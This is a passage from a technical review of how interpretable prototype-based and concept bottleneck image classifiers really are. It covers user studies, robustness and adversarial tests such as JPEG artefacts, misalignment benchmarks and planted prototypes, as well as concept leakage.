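In a second task, participants saw ProtoPNet's explanations for the four species with the highest totals for each photograph, in random order, and chose the species they thought was correct. They were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The standard deviation between participants was 30 percentage points, which with 50 people gives a rough 95% interval of 46% to 63% for mean accuracy.

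This result shows how often people reached the model's conclusion from the pictures alone, not how often they detected errors. Kim and colleagues used only four photographs because ProtoPNet's explanations took so long to go through. The model had classified all four correctly, so participants had no errors to find.

The heat-map studies included wrong predictions. People who saw BagNet's heat maps for photographs of everyday objects, without class names, identified the class the model had predicted 56.0% of the time, but the correct class only 42.0% of the time. Kim and colleagues don't find this surprising, since designers of such explanations want to show how a model reached its prediction, not where it is likely to fail.

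With ProtoTree, participants reached the correct species in 33.8% of cases. The tree in the study had 511 nodes, and the team's own trials had shown that the full explanation overwhelmed everyone, so participants made only the last two decisions. At each node, they judged whether the prototype was present in the photograph. These two yes-or-no decisions led to one of four possible species. If people were equally likely to agree with the model at either node, and the two decisions were independent, they agreed about 58% of the time at each (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.338), compared with 50% for guessing.

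Participants first practised on a small tree that sorted fruit by colour, number and shape, and answered 86.5% of the questions about it correctly. They knew how to follow the branches, so their difficulty seems to have been telling from the pictures which branch the model would take.

### Objections to the design, and a second set of experiments

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raise several objections to *HIVE*. It covers only two prototype models, both on the same dataset. Participants give fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people don't agree on what "somewhat similar" means. Matches are shown with ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can enclose much more than the area that matched. Participants also don't see the similarity scores, and they see the prototypes sorted by class, whereas the model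 compares the image with all of them.

The most important objection is to the hidden scores, because nobody can follow the prediction step without scores and weights. Kim and colleagues removed them so that people would judge similarity for themselves. *HIVE* is therefore a reasonable test of the visual check but not of the whole two-step procedure. The complaint about sorting by class is weaker, since ProtoPNet's scoring sheet also lists each species' prototypes separately. The objection to fine-grained ratings hardly affects the acceptance figures, which depend only on whether a rating falls in the upper or lower half of the scale.

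Davoodi and colleagues then ran their own experiments on Mechanical Turk with seven methods. Five were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet, ProtoPool and Deformable ProtoPNet. Each prototype in Deformable ProtoPNet consists of pieces that can shift position. The sixth, SPARROW, adds training terms that push prototypes to be distinct from one another and narrow in scope. The seventh, ACE, groups similar image segments into concepts and served as a baseline, though it is not a classifier. The team used images of birds from CUB, 196 car models, and seven groups of cats and dogs from ImageNet. They outlined the part of the heat map with activation values above 70% instead of using rectangles.

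Researchers avoided rating scales by showing people two items at a time, usually from different methods, and asking which was better. A later version added the options "both" and "none", so people could approve or reject both items. Workers had to pass a qualifying test without a mistake, and two of every ten questions were checks with known answers.

They asked about three things:

- whether the marked patch is a good reason to call the picture a bird, a car or a lion
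- whether a prototype and its match in a new photograph show the same concept
- which class the model predicted, given its ten highest-scoring prototypes

The table shows how often people approved of the patch, approved of the match, or named the right class.

| Method | Good patch | Same concept in the match | Model's prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
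| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

A model's success in one column is a poor predictor of its success in the next. People approved of nearly all of ProtoTree's patches but only about a third of its matches. Of the models designed to improve ProtoPNet's prototypes, SPARROW and Deformable ProtoPNet did worse than ProtoPNet in every column, while TesNet did better in the first two.

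### Recognising the concept

TesNet's 95% is weaker evidence that people understood its prototypes than it looks, because the question was easy. Workers had to imagine someone pointing at the patch and saying "this is an image of a bird because of this part". Any clear picture of a head or a wing passes that test. Passing doesn't show that the worker knew which property of the head the prototype detects, or that the head belongs to one species rather than another. The prototype with the red webbed feet, whose score depended mainly on hue, would probably have passed too.

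*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard with four properties. A prototype should correspond to something distinct that people recognise. Different prototypes should represent different things. A prototype should stay the same when the part is larger, shifted or rotated. It should also be relevant to the class, as a wheel is to a car but a pedestrian isn't.

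One study tested the relevance of prototypes with a game of "Guess who?", in which people see the prototypes of a class and try to name it. It used ten everyday classes from ImageNet so that participants wouldn't need expert knowledge. The 15 participants named the class correctly 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% of the time with ProtoTree. But they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class.

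The snowmobile class shows how both of ProtoPNet's figures can be true. Two of the class's ten prototypes show the whole vehicle, three show its skis and three show background. Anyone can guess the class from the two pictures of the vehicle, even without understanding the rest. But the model adds up the scores of all ten, so someone who recognises the class still doesn't know what most of the sum consists of. ProtoTree did worse because the prototypes near the top of the tree are shared by many classes. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues note that most of the prototypes on the path to "snowmobile" would make a person think of an aeroplane.

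They also made pictures for which the right concepts were known. Each class in their first artificial dataset contained three solid shapes, such as a cube, a sphere and a cone, and some shapes appeared in more than one class. Ideally, each prototype would show one shape. ProtoPNet was highly accurate, but several of its prototypes were nearly identical, some covered parts of two shapes, and every prototype of one class showed background.

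In a simpler dataset, each class had two shapes that no other class had. Both of a class's prototypes came to represent the same shape. One shape was enough to identify the class, so nothing in the training loss encouraged the network to learn the other. A person who reads the prototypes as a description of the class would conclude that the class contains only that shape.

### Agreeing with the match

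Davoodi and colleagues chose the prototypes that mattered most for each classification, but people approved fewer than half of each model's matches. They conclude that all the models fail to make the matched regions resemble the prototypes.

The true approval rates may be somewhat higher. Workers were first told to select the closer pair and only then told about the "both" option, so some may have picked the better of two good matches. ProtoPNet's approval rate ranged from 31% when its matches appeared next to ACE's to 49% when they appeared next to TesNet's. Each combination had only about 94 comparisons on average, so chance explains part of this difference, but approval may also have depended on the other matches on the screen.

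The outlines are another possible cause. They still come from the enlarged activation map, and Xu-Darme and colleagues found that for ProtoTree this map often marks background although the score depends on the bird. A worker who saw an outline around a branch was right to reject the match as displayed, but the network may have responded to the bird. Someone relying on the display would see a poor match in either case.

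*HIVE* compared people's similarity ratings with the models' scores. People rated each pair of prototype and matched region from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). For ProtoTree, there was almost no correlation (0.06) between ratings and scores, so pairs the model scored as similar looked hardly more alike to people than other pairs did.

ProtoPNet's scores aren't comparable between photographs, so Kim and colleagues ranked the prototypes by score, with rank 1 for the highest, and compared the ranks with people's average ratings. If the two agreed, the ratings would fall as the rank number rose, giving a negative correlation. The correlation was −0.25 in the study where people chose among four species and −0.52 in the study where they judged one prediction. Neither was statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues infer a gap between how the model measures similarity and how people judge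 it.

The data are too few to support that inference. The published p-values (0.49 and 0.12) are consistent with ten data points, presumably one for each rank. With ten points, a negative correlation has to be about −0.63 or stronger to be significant at the 5% level. Both correlations have the sign that agreement would produce. A rough 95% interval for the larger one, −0.52, runs from −0.87 to +0.16, so it is compatible with close agreement as well as with none. The ProtoTree result and Davoodi's approval rates are better evidence of a mismatch.

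People used their ratings as the design intends. In both ProtoPNet studies, they rated the prototypes of species they judged correct 2.9 for similarity on average, and those of species they judged wrong 2.0 or 2.1. They evidently understood that the model predicts the species whose prototypes look most like the bird. But they applied this rule to their own impressions of similarity, which often differed from the model's.

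Davoodi and colleagues explained why a model can be accurate without good matches. They trained TesNet on the seven groups of cats and dogs with only one prototype per group. It reached about 88% accuracy, but its prototypes looked very unlike the regions they matched. The model classifies a fox correctly as long as the picture is closer to the fox prototype than to the other six, even if it isn't close to the fox prototype in absolute terms. A short list of prototypes is easier to read, but it can make this problem worse.

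### Following the scores

The high figures in the last column of Davoodi's table come from a task much closer to the prediction step. For each photograph, workers saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes, each with its class number and a confidence value. The top prototype had a confidence of 100%, and the others had values in proportion to their scores. Workers then guessed which class the model had predicted, and for ProtoPNet they were right 96.0% of the time.

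Someone could do well at this task without looking at the pictures, by finding the class number that appears most often or has the most confidence behind it. The task can still test whether people can follow the sum, which is what the argument by Rudin and colleagues requires, but the result isn't evidence for the visual check. Although the 54.5% in *HIVE* and the 96.0% here come from different photographs and questions, the main difference is that people had to judge similarity by eye in *HIVE* and could read it off the screen here. People followed the arithmetic well when they had the similarity scores, but they couldn't reliably judge similarity themselves.

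Davoodi and colleagues also left out every photograph for which the model's prediction changed when it used only the ten prototypes. This made little difference for ProtoPNet, which usually made the same prediction with ten. ProtoPool did so only 12% of the time with ten prototypes and 39% of the time with 100 of its 202. Even on the photographs that remained, workers guessed ProtoPool's prediction less than half the time.

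The team attributes this to shared prototypes. Each ProtoPool prototype can count towards several species, so the display listed the three main ones. A worker looking at ten prototypes then had up to 30 class numbers to consider, and the description of the display does not include any weights. Sharing prototypes shortens the list a person has to learn, but it makes each row harder to read unless she can also see how many points the row gives each species.

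### Ratings of generated prototypes in 2026

Later work has continued to rely on questionnaires. In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) explain an ordinary classifier with prototypes that come from an image generator instead of from training photographs. They freeze the classifier and learn a rotation of its latent space so that each coordinate responds, as far as possible, to a single concept. The last layer undoes the rotation, so every prediction stays the same. To make the prototypes for a coordinate, they adjust the generator's text input until its pictures activate that coordinate much more strongly than the others.

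Participants filled in an anonymous online form about three images from CUB and three from ImageNet. They rated on five-point scales how similar the prototypes were to the image, whether they could see the prototypes' features in it, and whether the prototypes in a row belonged together. High ratings would mean that people recognise the concepts and accept the matches, but not that the classifier relied on those features. Participants did not have to decide whether a prediction was wrong.

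In the one question that had a right answer, people chose between prototypes for the classes that the image activated most strongly and prototypes for randomly selected classes. On ImageNet they were right 73% of the time. This is better than guessing, but a person can succeed without understanding the classifier by choosing the pictures that look most like the image, such as other tortoises when the image shows a tortoise.

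Borycki and colleagues list 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, two earlier methods that take their prototypes from real images. They don't state how many people took part, but the p-values allow an estimate. The p-value for *ProDG* (0.00003) fits about 60 answers, or some 20 people with three images each, while EPIC's (0.0008) would need about 500 answers. The figures therefore probably come from separate studies, and *ProDG*'s lead of 14 to 16 points may be partly due to different questions or images.

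Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision, with 1 as the best rank. *ProDG* averaged 1.85, InfoDisent 1.95 and EPIC 2.20. Borycki and colleagues report a significant difference between *ProDG* and InfoDisent, which are 0.10 apart, but not between *ProDG* and EPIC, which are 0.35 apart. These results are inconsistent because, under the test they used, a larger gap must be significant if a smaller one is. The ranking therefore gives no reason to prefer any of the methods.

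### What people would give up for an explanation

At the end of each *HIVE* study, participants said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to switch to it from the one they had just used. On average they wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds for education, 8.2 points for automatic grocery checkouts and 10.9 points for self-driving cars. Prototype models are now at most about 3 points less accurate than strong black boxes, so going by these answers, most people would accept the loss.

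The explanations were of limited help in the task, but many participants didn't realise this while they were working. Across the 19 studies, people rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after they saw their results. One wrote that they thought they "had a good idea of the model" and were surprised to score little better than chance. People who feel they understand an explanation may therefore trust it more than their performance justifies. The checking also took time. In the ProtoPNet study with ten photographs, participants spent 16.4 minutes on average, about twice as long as people with heat maps.

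None of these studies reports recruiting professional experts in the subject of the images, and Kim and colleagues name this as a limitation. An ornithologist or a radiologist could do better with the same explanations, because she knows which features separate similar classes and would notice if the decisive one were missing. She could also reject a wrong prediction without looking at the prototypes. To measure what the prototypes add, a study would have to compare experts who see only the image, experts who also see the prediction, and experts who see both along with the prototypes. It would also have to report their accuracy separately for cases where the model is wrong.

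## Tests of whether a prototype keeps its meaning when the image changes

Someone who has checked that a prototype matches woodpeckers' heads expects it to keep matching them in photographs she hasn't seen. Researchers have tested this by altering photographs and recording where the match moves and how its score changes.

Hoffmann and colleagues propose that a ProtoPNet should give two patches a high similarity score if and only if they look similar to a human. They derive this condition from the way people explain their judgements to one another. "This head looks like that head" helps a listener only if she finds the heads similar for the same reasons as the speaker. If the network bases its score on something else, she would have to look for it in the latent space, whose numbers nobody can read. They tested the two directions of the condition separately.

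### A head prototype that matches a stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether a high score implies a visible likeness. They took bird photographs that the model had classified correctly and, for each, a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would lower the prototype's score there and raise it on an unrelated part of the bird. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which they describe as imperceptible. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received. The model still predicted the right species, so the error was visible only in the heat map.

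They also measured how often this works, using 200 correctly classified photographs and the five highest-scoring prototypes for each. An attempt succeeded if it moved at least one of the five to a different place. They succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18 and on 93.0% with one built on ResNet-34. These rates overstate how often the result would look absurd, because any new location counted if it outscored the old one.

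Someone has to compute such changes for a particular model and photograph, so they are unlikely to occur by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues call the result "not overly surprising", since neural networks are known to be vulnerable to crafted noise. The result still shows that a high score does not prove a visible likeness.

### Compression as a hidden clue

For the other direction, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail and leaves faint artefacts. They compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species out of the 200 in CUB at 20% quality, and trained ProtoPNets on the mix of compressed and uncompressed photographs. Then they showed each model the same test photographs with and without compression. In their examples, the best-matching prototype scored highly on the compressed photograph and far lower on the original,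 although the two looked alike. The highest-ranking prototypes also often differed between the two versions.

Accuracy shows how much the models relied on the artefacts.

| Underlying network | Test photographs compressed like the training set | Original test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The artefacts narrow the choice from 200 species to 100, so a model that can detect them has an easier task. If accuracy on the 100 untouched species stayed at about 80%, the models must have correctly classified only 9% to 18% of the photographs of the other 100 once the artefacts were gone.

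This failure matters more in practice than the moving head because it can happen by accident, whenever the pictures of different classes come from different sources. If one hospital supplies most of the scans of a disease and another most of the healthy ones, a trace left by the scanner could have the same effect as the compression. Accuracy would still look good on held-out pictures from the same sources, as it does in the middle column. The person would see a head matched with a head and approve it, because a heat map can show where a match is but not that its score depends on artefacts spread over the whole picture. Even if she noticed the artefacts, nothing on the screen would connect them with the score.

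Hoffmann and colleagues present their work as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They tested one design on three underlying networks and one dataset, and most of their evidence about scores comes from selected examples where the experiment succeeded. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence because they cover the whole test set.

They also tried to repair both problems. Adversarial training, which adds crafted noise to the training images, cut the success rate of the head experiment from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% with ResNet-34. But accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%. Fixing the compression problem reduced accuracy much less. When every training photograph had a 50% chance of compression, whatever its species, the artefacts no longer indicated the species. Accuracy on original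 photographs was then between 76.3% and 77.7%, at most about 2 points below that of ProtoPNets trained without compression. The scores became steadier but still varied. This remedy only works for someone who already suspects compression, and a trace that nobody has thought of would stay in the model.

### Whether a prototype stays on one body part

Selected examples can't show how common such failures are. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) introduced two automatic measures, the consistency score (which Carmichael and colleagues also use) and the stability score. For each prototype and photograph, a program centres a fixed-size window on the peak of the enlarged activation map and lists which of CUB's 15 marked body parts fall inside it.

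- **Consistency** is the share of a model's prototypes whose window contains the same body part in at least 80% of their species' test photographs.
- **Stability** compares each photograph with a noisy copy. A prototype's stability is the share of its species' test photographs in which the window contains exactly the same parts before and after the noise. The model's score is the average over its prototypes.

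Suppose a species has ten test photographs, and a prototype's window contains the eye in nine of them, the crown in eight and the beak in six. The highest share is 90%, so the prototype is consistent. If noise changes which parts the window contains in four photographs, the prototype's stability is 60%.

Huang and colleagues show two prototypes of the yellow-billed cuckoo. One lands on the head 97% of the time. The other moves between the wing, belly and feet, and no single part accounts for anywhere near 80% of its locations. The next table gives their results for models built on ResNet-34.

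| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

Across five underlying networks, ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6%. By this measure, at least two thirds of its prototypes don't represent the same part across photographs, even within a single species. Huang and colleagues' model does better partly because its late layers are trained to preserve the spatial layout of the early ones, which makes each grid cell more likely to represent the corresponding place in the image.

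They also report that more accurate models tend to be more consistent, and argue that a model will make mistakes if it compares a head with a stomach. The table fits this, but elsewhere they report that five combined ProtoTrees, using a network pretrained on a large collection of wildlife photographs, reached 87.2% accuracy with a consistency of only 16.8%. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that each prototype keeps to one part.

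Both measures record where a match is, but not how high it scores. If removing compression lowered a head prototype's score from 6 to 1 but left the peak on the head, the prototype would still count as perfectly stable. It could also be perfectly consistent while responding only to artefacts in the head region. Stability is also sometimes too strict, because a window that shifts slightly and loses the beak counts as a change even if it is still on the head. The window also comes from the enlarged activation map, which can put a match in the wrong place.

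The measures remain in use. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts them to FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with exact part labels. Carretero and colleagues (2026) report that *OPAL* ranks second among prototype models on consistency and stability. They measured both only on CUB because their other four datasets have no part labels.

### Changing everything except the marked region

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, by Sacha, Jura and colleagues, needs no marked parts. It takes the highest-scoring prototype in a photograph and draws a rectangle around the top 10% of its enlarged activation map. A search then alters only the pixels *outside* the rectangle, so as to lower the prototype's score as far as possible. If the score really came from inside, nothing should happen. The benchmark reports four numbers:

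- The activation change is the fraction of the score that is lost. In one example, a prototype lost 75%, as if a score of 4 had dropped to 1.
- The location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new rectangles divided by their combined area. If a rectangle 60 pixels square moves 20 pixels to the right, the overlap is 2,400 pixels and the combined area 4,800, so the location change is 50%.
- The rank change is the increase in the number of other species' prototypes that outscore this one.
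- The accuracy change is the difference in accuracy between the original and the altered photographs.

In 2026, Janusz and colleagues published results on this benchmark for older and newer models, including ProtoViT, a successor of ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer.

| Model | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% → 68.2% |
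| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 21.7% | 1.3 | 85.4% → 82.8% |
| InfoDisent | 0.1% | 0.4% | 13.7 | 83.7% → 67.2% |
| *ProtoQuant*, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.8% | 11.7% | 0.3 | 87.9% → 86.2% |
| *ProtoQuant*, DeiT-Small | 0.1% | 20.3% | 0.2 | 85.2% → 84.9% |

On average, changes in a region that ProtoPNet's display presents as irrelevant lower its highest score by almost a quarter. *ProtoQuant* keeps nearly all of its accuracy, which Janusz and colleagues attribute to its frozen network and fixed codebook. The low figures need careful interpretation. InfoDisent's top score and rectangle barely move, yet its accuracy drops by 16 points, presumably because the scores of other species' prototypes rise toward the top one. With *ProtoQuant* on DeiT-Small, the score is stable but the rectangle moves by 20%. Janusz and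 colleagues attribute the movement to inaccurate display methods, but that inaccuracy is still a problem for a person who relies on the display. *ProtoQuant*'s scores also can't exceed 1, and if a match is very close to that ceiling, the search may get too little guidance to find the most damaging changes.

Sacha and colleagues also propose a remedy. During training, the model processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the matched region blacked out, and the loss penalises differences between the two activation maps. Covering random rectangles with grey or noise helps further. The remedy improved all four older models they tested, ProtoPNet the most and ProtoPool the least, and made training take about 40% longer. TesNet was already fairly robust and stayed so after they removed its special loss terms, so they suspect its similarity measure is the reason.

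### Removing the marked part

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) tests vision transformers by replacing a part's pixels with the average colour and measuring how much evidence the model still credits to that part. If the evidence came from the part, it should disappear. Existing part-based and prototype models kept 75% to 95% of it, so a person looking at the display would still see a high score for a wing that had been erased. The remaining evidence must have come from the rest of the photograph.

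Tomczyk and colleagues also passed each explained region through the network alone, so that its patches couldn't exchange information with any others. Accuracy on CUB fell by 33 points for the two least affected models, by 40 for a transformer version of ProtoPNet, and by 82 for ProtoViT, which was left close to chance. Part of this fall may have occurred because the networks had never processed isolated regions, so the researchers retrained the last layers on such regions. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

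ProtoViT does well on the benchmark by Sacha and colleagues but worst here, probably because limited pixel changes leave the surroundings recognisable, whereas isolation removes them. A low activation change is therefore weak evidence that a score comes from the marked region.

Tomczyk and colleagues' own model encodes each part separately and lets information pass only between pairs of parts, each of which has its own row in the sum. After masking, it kept 3% of a part's evidence. Its explanations also predicted the effect of removing a part better than the other models' did, with a rank correlation of 0.94 against at most 0.34. It was more accurate than the other models on average across 11 datasets, although its main version uses a very large network.

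Restricting which parts of an image a classifier uses as evidence doesn't by itself make its predictions stable. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) used an image generator to make controlled changes to images and counted how often predictions changed. PIXPNET, whose scores depend on limited areas of the image, changed its prediction more often than an ordinary ResNet in all four settings. In a related test that used many noisy copies of each image, neither model was consistently better.

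### A bird classifier with car prototypes

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) changed the prototypes instead of the photographs. They gave ProtoViT, trained to recognise the 200 bird species in CUB, prototypes from photographs of cars. In another version, they used prototypes from bird species that are not in CUB. The table shows accuracy on CUB for three underlying networks.

| Underlying network | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
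|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the two better networks, the loss from using car parts was at most 2.5 points. For one photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important evidence was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes matched black wings with black car doors, or orange feathers with orange paint.

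Baniecki and Biecek emphasize that these pairs are absurd but not random. A person who sees only two small patches, both round and shiny or both orange, may well agree that they look alike. Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias and argue that it also occurs when the prototypes are real birds. They conclude that prototype networks are at most explainable, not interpretable, and offer no stronger guarantee of correctness than a black box.

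That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The car prototypes were planted deliberately, and anyone who saw the full photographs behind them would notice at once. Prototypes from other bird species would be much harder to spot. The accuracy figures do show that a model can classify birds well without prototypes that mean anything for birds. This is likely because the prototypes serve as landmarks, and an image's similarities to 2,000 scattered points can identify its location in latent space whatever the points depict. Davoodi and colleagues similarly found that TesNet classified animals accurately with prototypes that looked very unlike their matches.

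Baniecki and Biecek also tested PIP-Nets that classify skin lesions and bone x-rays. They showed that someone who controls training can train a network to change its prediction when a small mark appears in a corner of the image, and that the display often doesn't highlight the mark. The mark changed 75% to 97% of predictions, depending on the network and dataset. Inspecting the prototypes beforehand might not reveal the manipulation, because the pictures that illustrate them don't contain the mark.

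The same study casts doubt on PIP-Net's ability to abstain. The original PIP-Net for cats and dogs rejected most bird photographs, but the medical PIP-Nets accepted about 65% of them as the kind of image they were trained on, and never abstained. Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to be harder to manipulate, because a person can check a named concept against the picture, but they did not test this.

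## Named concepts, and scores that carry more than the name says

A person checking a named concept knows what to look for. With a concept bottleneck model, she reads "red bill: 0.93" and looks for a red bill. She doesn't need a training photograph for comparison, and she knows the concept is a colour rather than a shape. A ProtoPNet's concepts have no names, so she has to compare two patches and work out what they have in common.

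In other ways she has less information. Most of these models don't mark where they found a concept, so she can't see whether the score came from the bill or from something that tends to appear with red bills. She can also only answer yes or no, while the prediction step uses the exact score. Nobody can tell by eye whether a bill should score 0.93 or 0.97, but the difference changes the final sum.

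Koh and colleagues trained their models in 2020 on images with a yes-or-no label for every concept. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, summarise the three ways of training that Koh's team introduced:

- In independent training, the concept network learns from images and true concept labels, while the final classifier learns from true concept labels and classes. The two meet only when the model is in use.
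- In sequential training, the concept network learns first, and the final classifier then learns from its predicted scores.
- In joint training, both learn together by minimising λ times the error on the concepts plus the error on the classes. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network and the concept names mean nothing.

### Where the names come from

Human labels are the most direct and most expensive source of concept names. For CUB, Parisini and colleagues use 112 labels per photograph. Few other datasets have similar labels, so many later models are post-hoc bottlenecks, in which researchers freeze a trained network and add a concept layer and a classifier on top.

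Image-text models such as CLIP make this possible without human labels. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into points in the same latent space, and a picture's score for "red bill" is the similarity between its point and the phrase's. A language model usually writes the phrases. Some can't be checked by eye, such as "spicy" and "loud", two examples given in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Others are wrong for the picture. In *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026), the CLIP-based model activated "orange streaks" for a photograph of a belted kingfisher that had none.

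CLIP can also supply training labels for a concept layer on another network, as in the Label-Free CBM. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) instead takes the labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches a picture for things described in words.

A third approach starts from what the network already represents and names it afterwards. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a list of features into another list, often longer, in which most values are zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the sum of the absolute values in the new list. The second penalty is the same L1 penalty that makes linear layers sparse. Ideally, each value in the new list responds to one concept.

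De Santis and colleagues give a multimodal language model, GPT-4.1, ten images that strongly activate one of these values and ten that don't, and ask it for a short description. They treat the description only as a hypothesis, so they have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images for the presence of the described concept and train a new concept layer on those labels. The final score therefore reflects the named concept, at least as GPT-4.1 applies it, rather than the original value, which might respond to something else. They report that their model is more accurate than earlier bottleneck models that use equally few concepts per decision.

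*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) also finds candidate concepts with a sparse autoencoder but scores them differently. Its model, PCBM-ReD, approximates the picture's point in CLIP's latent space by a weighted sum of a few phrases' points, and the weights are the concept scores. The model classifies this weighted sum and discards whatever the phrases couldn't reproduce. The table gives the paper's accuracy figures for CUB, all with the same CLIP network.

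| Model | Source of the concepts and their labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier without concepts | none | 72.1% |
| PCBM-ReD | sparse autoencoder, named by language models | 72.0% |
| DN-CBM | sparse autoencoder, named by CLIP | 68.4% |
| VLG-CBM | language model and object detector | 66.0% |
| Original concept bottleneck model | people | 65.1% |
| Label-Free CBM | language model and CLIP | 62.4% |

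Averaged over CUB and two sets of everyday objects, PCBM-ReD's accuracy almost stops rising at 300 concepts, and Gong and colleagues call its accuracy with 50 reasonable. These counts cover the whole vocabulary, and the model uses only a few phrases for each picture. The match with the linear classifier is expected, because the model selects phrases for how well they rebuild the features that the linear classifier uses. The match therefore doesn't show that the phrases describe the birds. A study with 39 volunteers provides some evidence that they do. The volunteers rated how well the explanations described the images and preferred PCBM-ReD's to those of two alternatives.

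### Two digits that should reveal nothing

Even when a concept is named correctly, its score may carry information the name doesn't describe. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this leakage with an experiment that *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes and repeats. The model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". The researchers removed every 3 and every 4 from the training and test images, so the correct answer for both concepts is always no. Four of the eight remaining digits are odd and four are even, so a model that knew only the concepts would be right about half the time. Mahinpei's team measured an accuracy of about 69%.

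The concept network had learned to give every image a low score, but the scores varied slightly with the digit's shape. Suppose that most odd digits get about 0.001 for "this is a 3" and most even ones about 0.004. A person who checks either score will correctly agree that there is no 3, but the final classifier can separate odd from even with a threshold at 0.002. The team used sequential training, so the concept network was trained without the labels "odd" and "even" and had no incentive to encode the answer. Its scores still kept enough information about each digit's shape for the final classifier to use.

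In Lockhart's own version of the experiment, accuracy was 67.3% with the raw scores and 50.5% after rounding each score to yes or no. When the 3s and 4s were put back, accuracy was 64.2% with the raw scores and 59.6% with the rounded ones. The rounded result is almost exactly the 60% expected from the two concepts alone, since they settle the fifth of the images that show a 3 or a 4, and guessing gets half of the others right.

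Lockhart and colleagues explain the effect with points scattered around four centres in a plane. Points in the upper half have the concept and points in the lower half don't. If the concept score depends only on a point's height *h*, through the usual formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*h*</sup>), the four centres get these scores:

| Height | Concept present | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | 0.88 | B |
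| 1 | yes | 0.73 | A |
| −1 | no | 0.27 | B |
| −2 | no | 0.12 | A |

Each class has one group with the concept and one without, so knowing only whether the concept is present doesn't help predict the class. The raw scores are enough to identify the class when every example sits at its group's centre. In the experiment, the examples were spread around those centres, and a classifier reached 85.6% accuracy with raw scores and 49.5% with rounded ones.

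### Why accurate concepts can still leak

Every score in that table is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. Accuracy records only the side, while leakage uses the distance from the threshold. To measure it, Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, written *I*(*a*; *b*), which is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. If *c* is the true concept, *ĉ* the predicted score and *y* the class label, a concept leaks information about the class when

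*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) > *I*(*c*; *y*)

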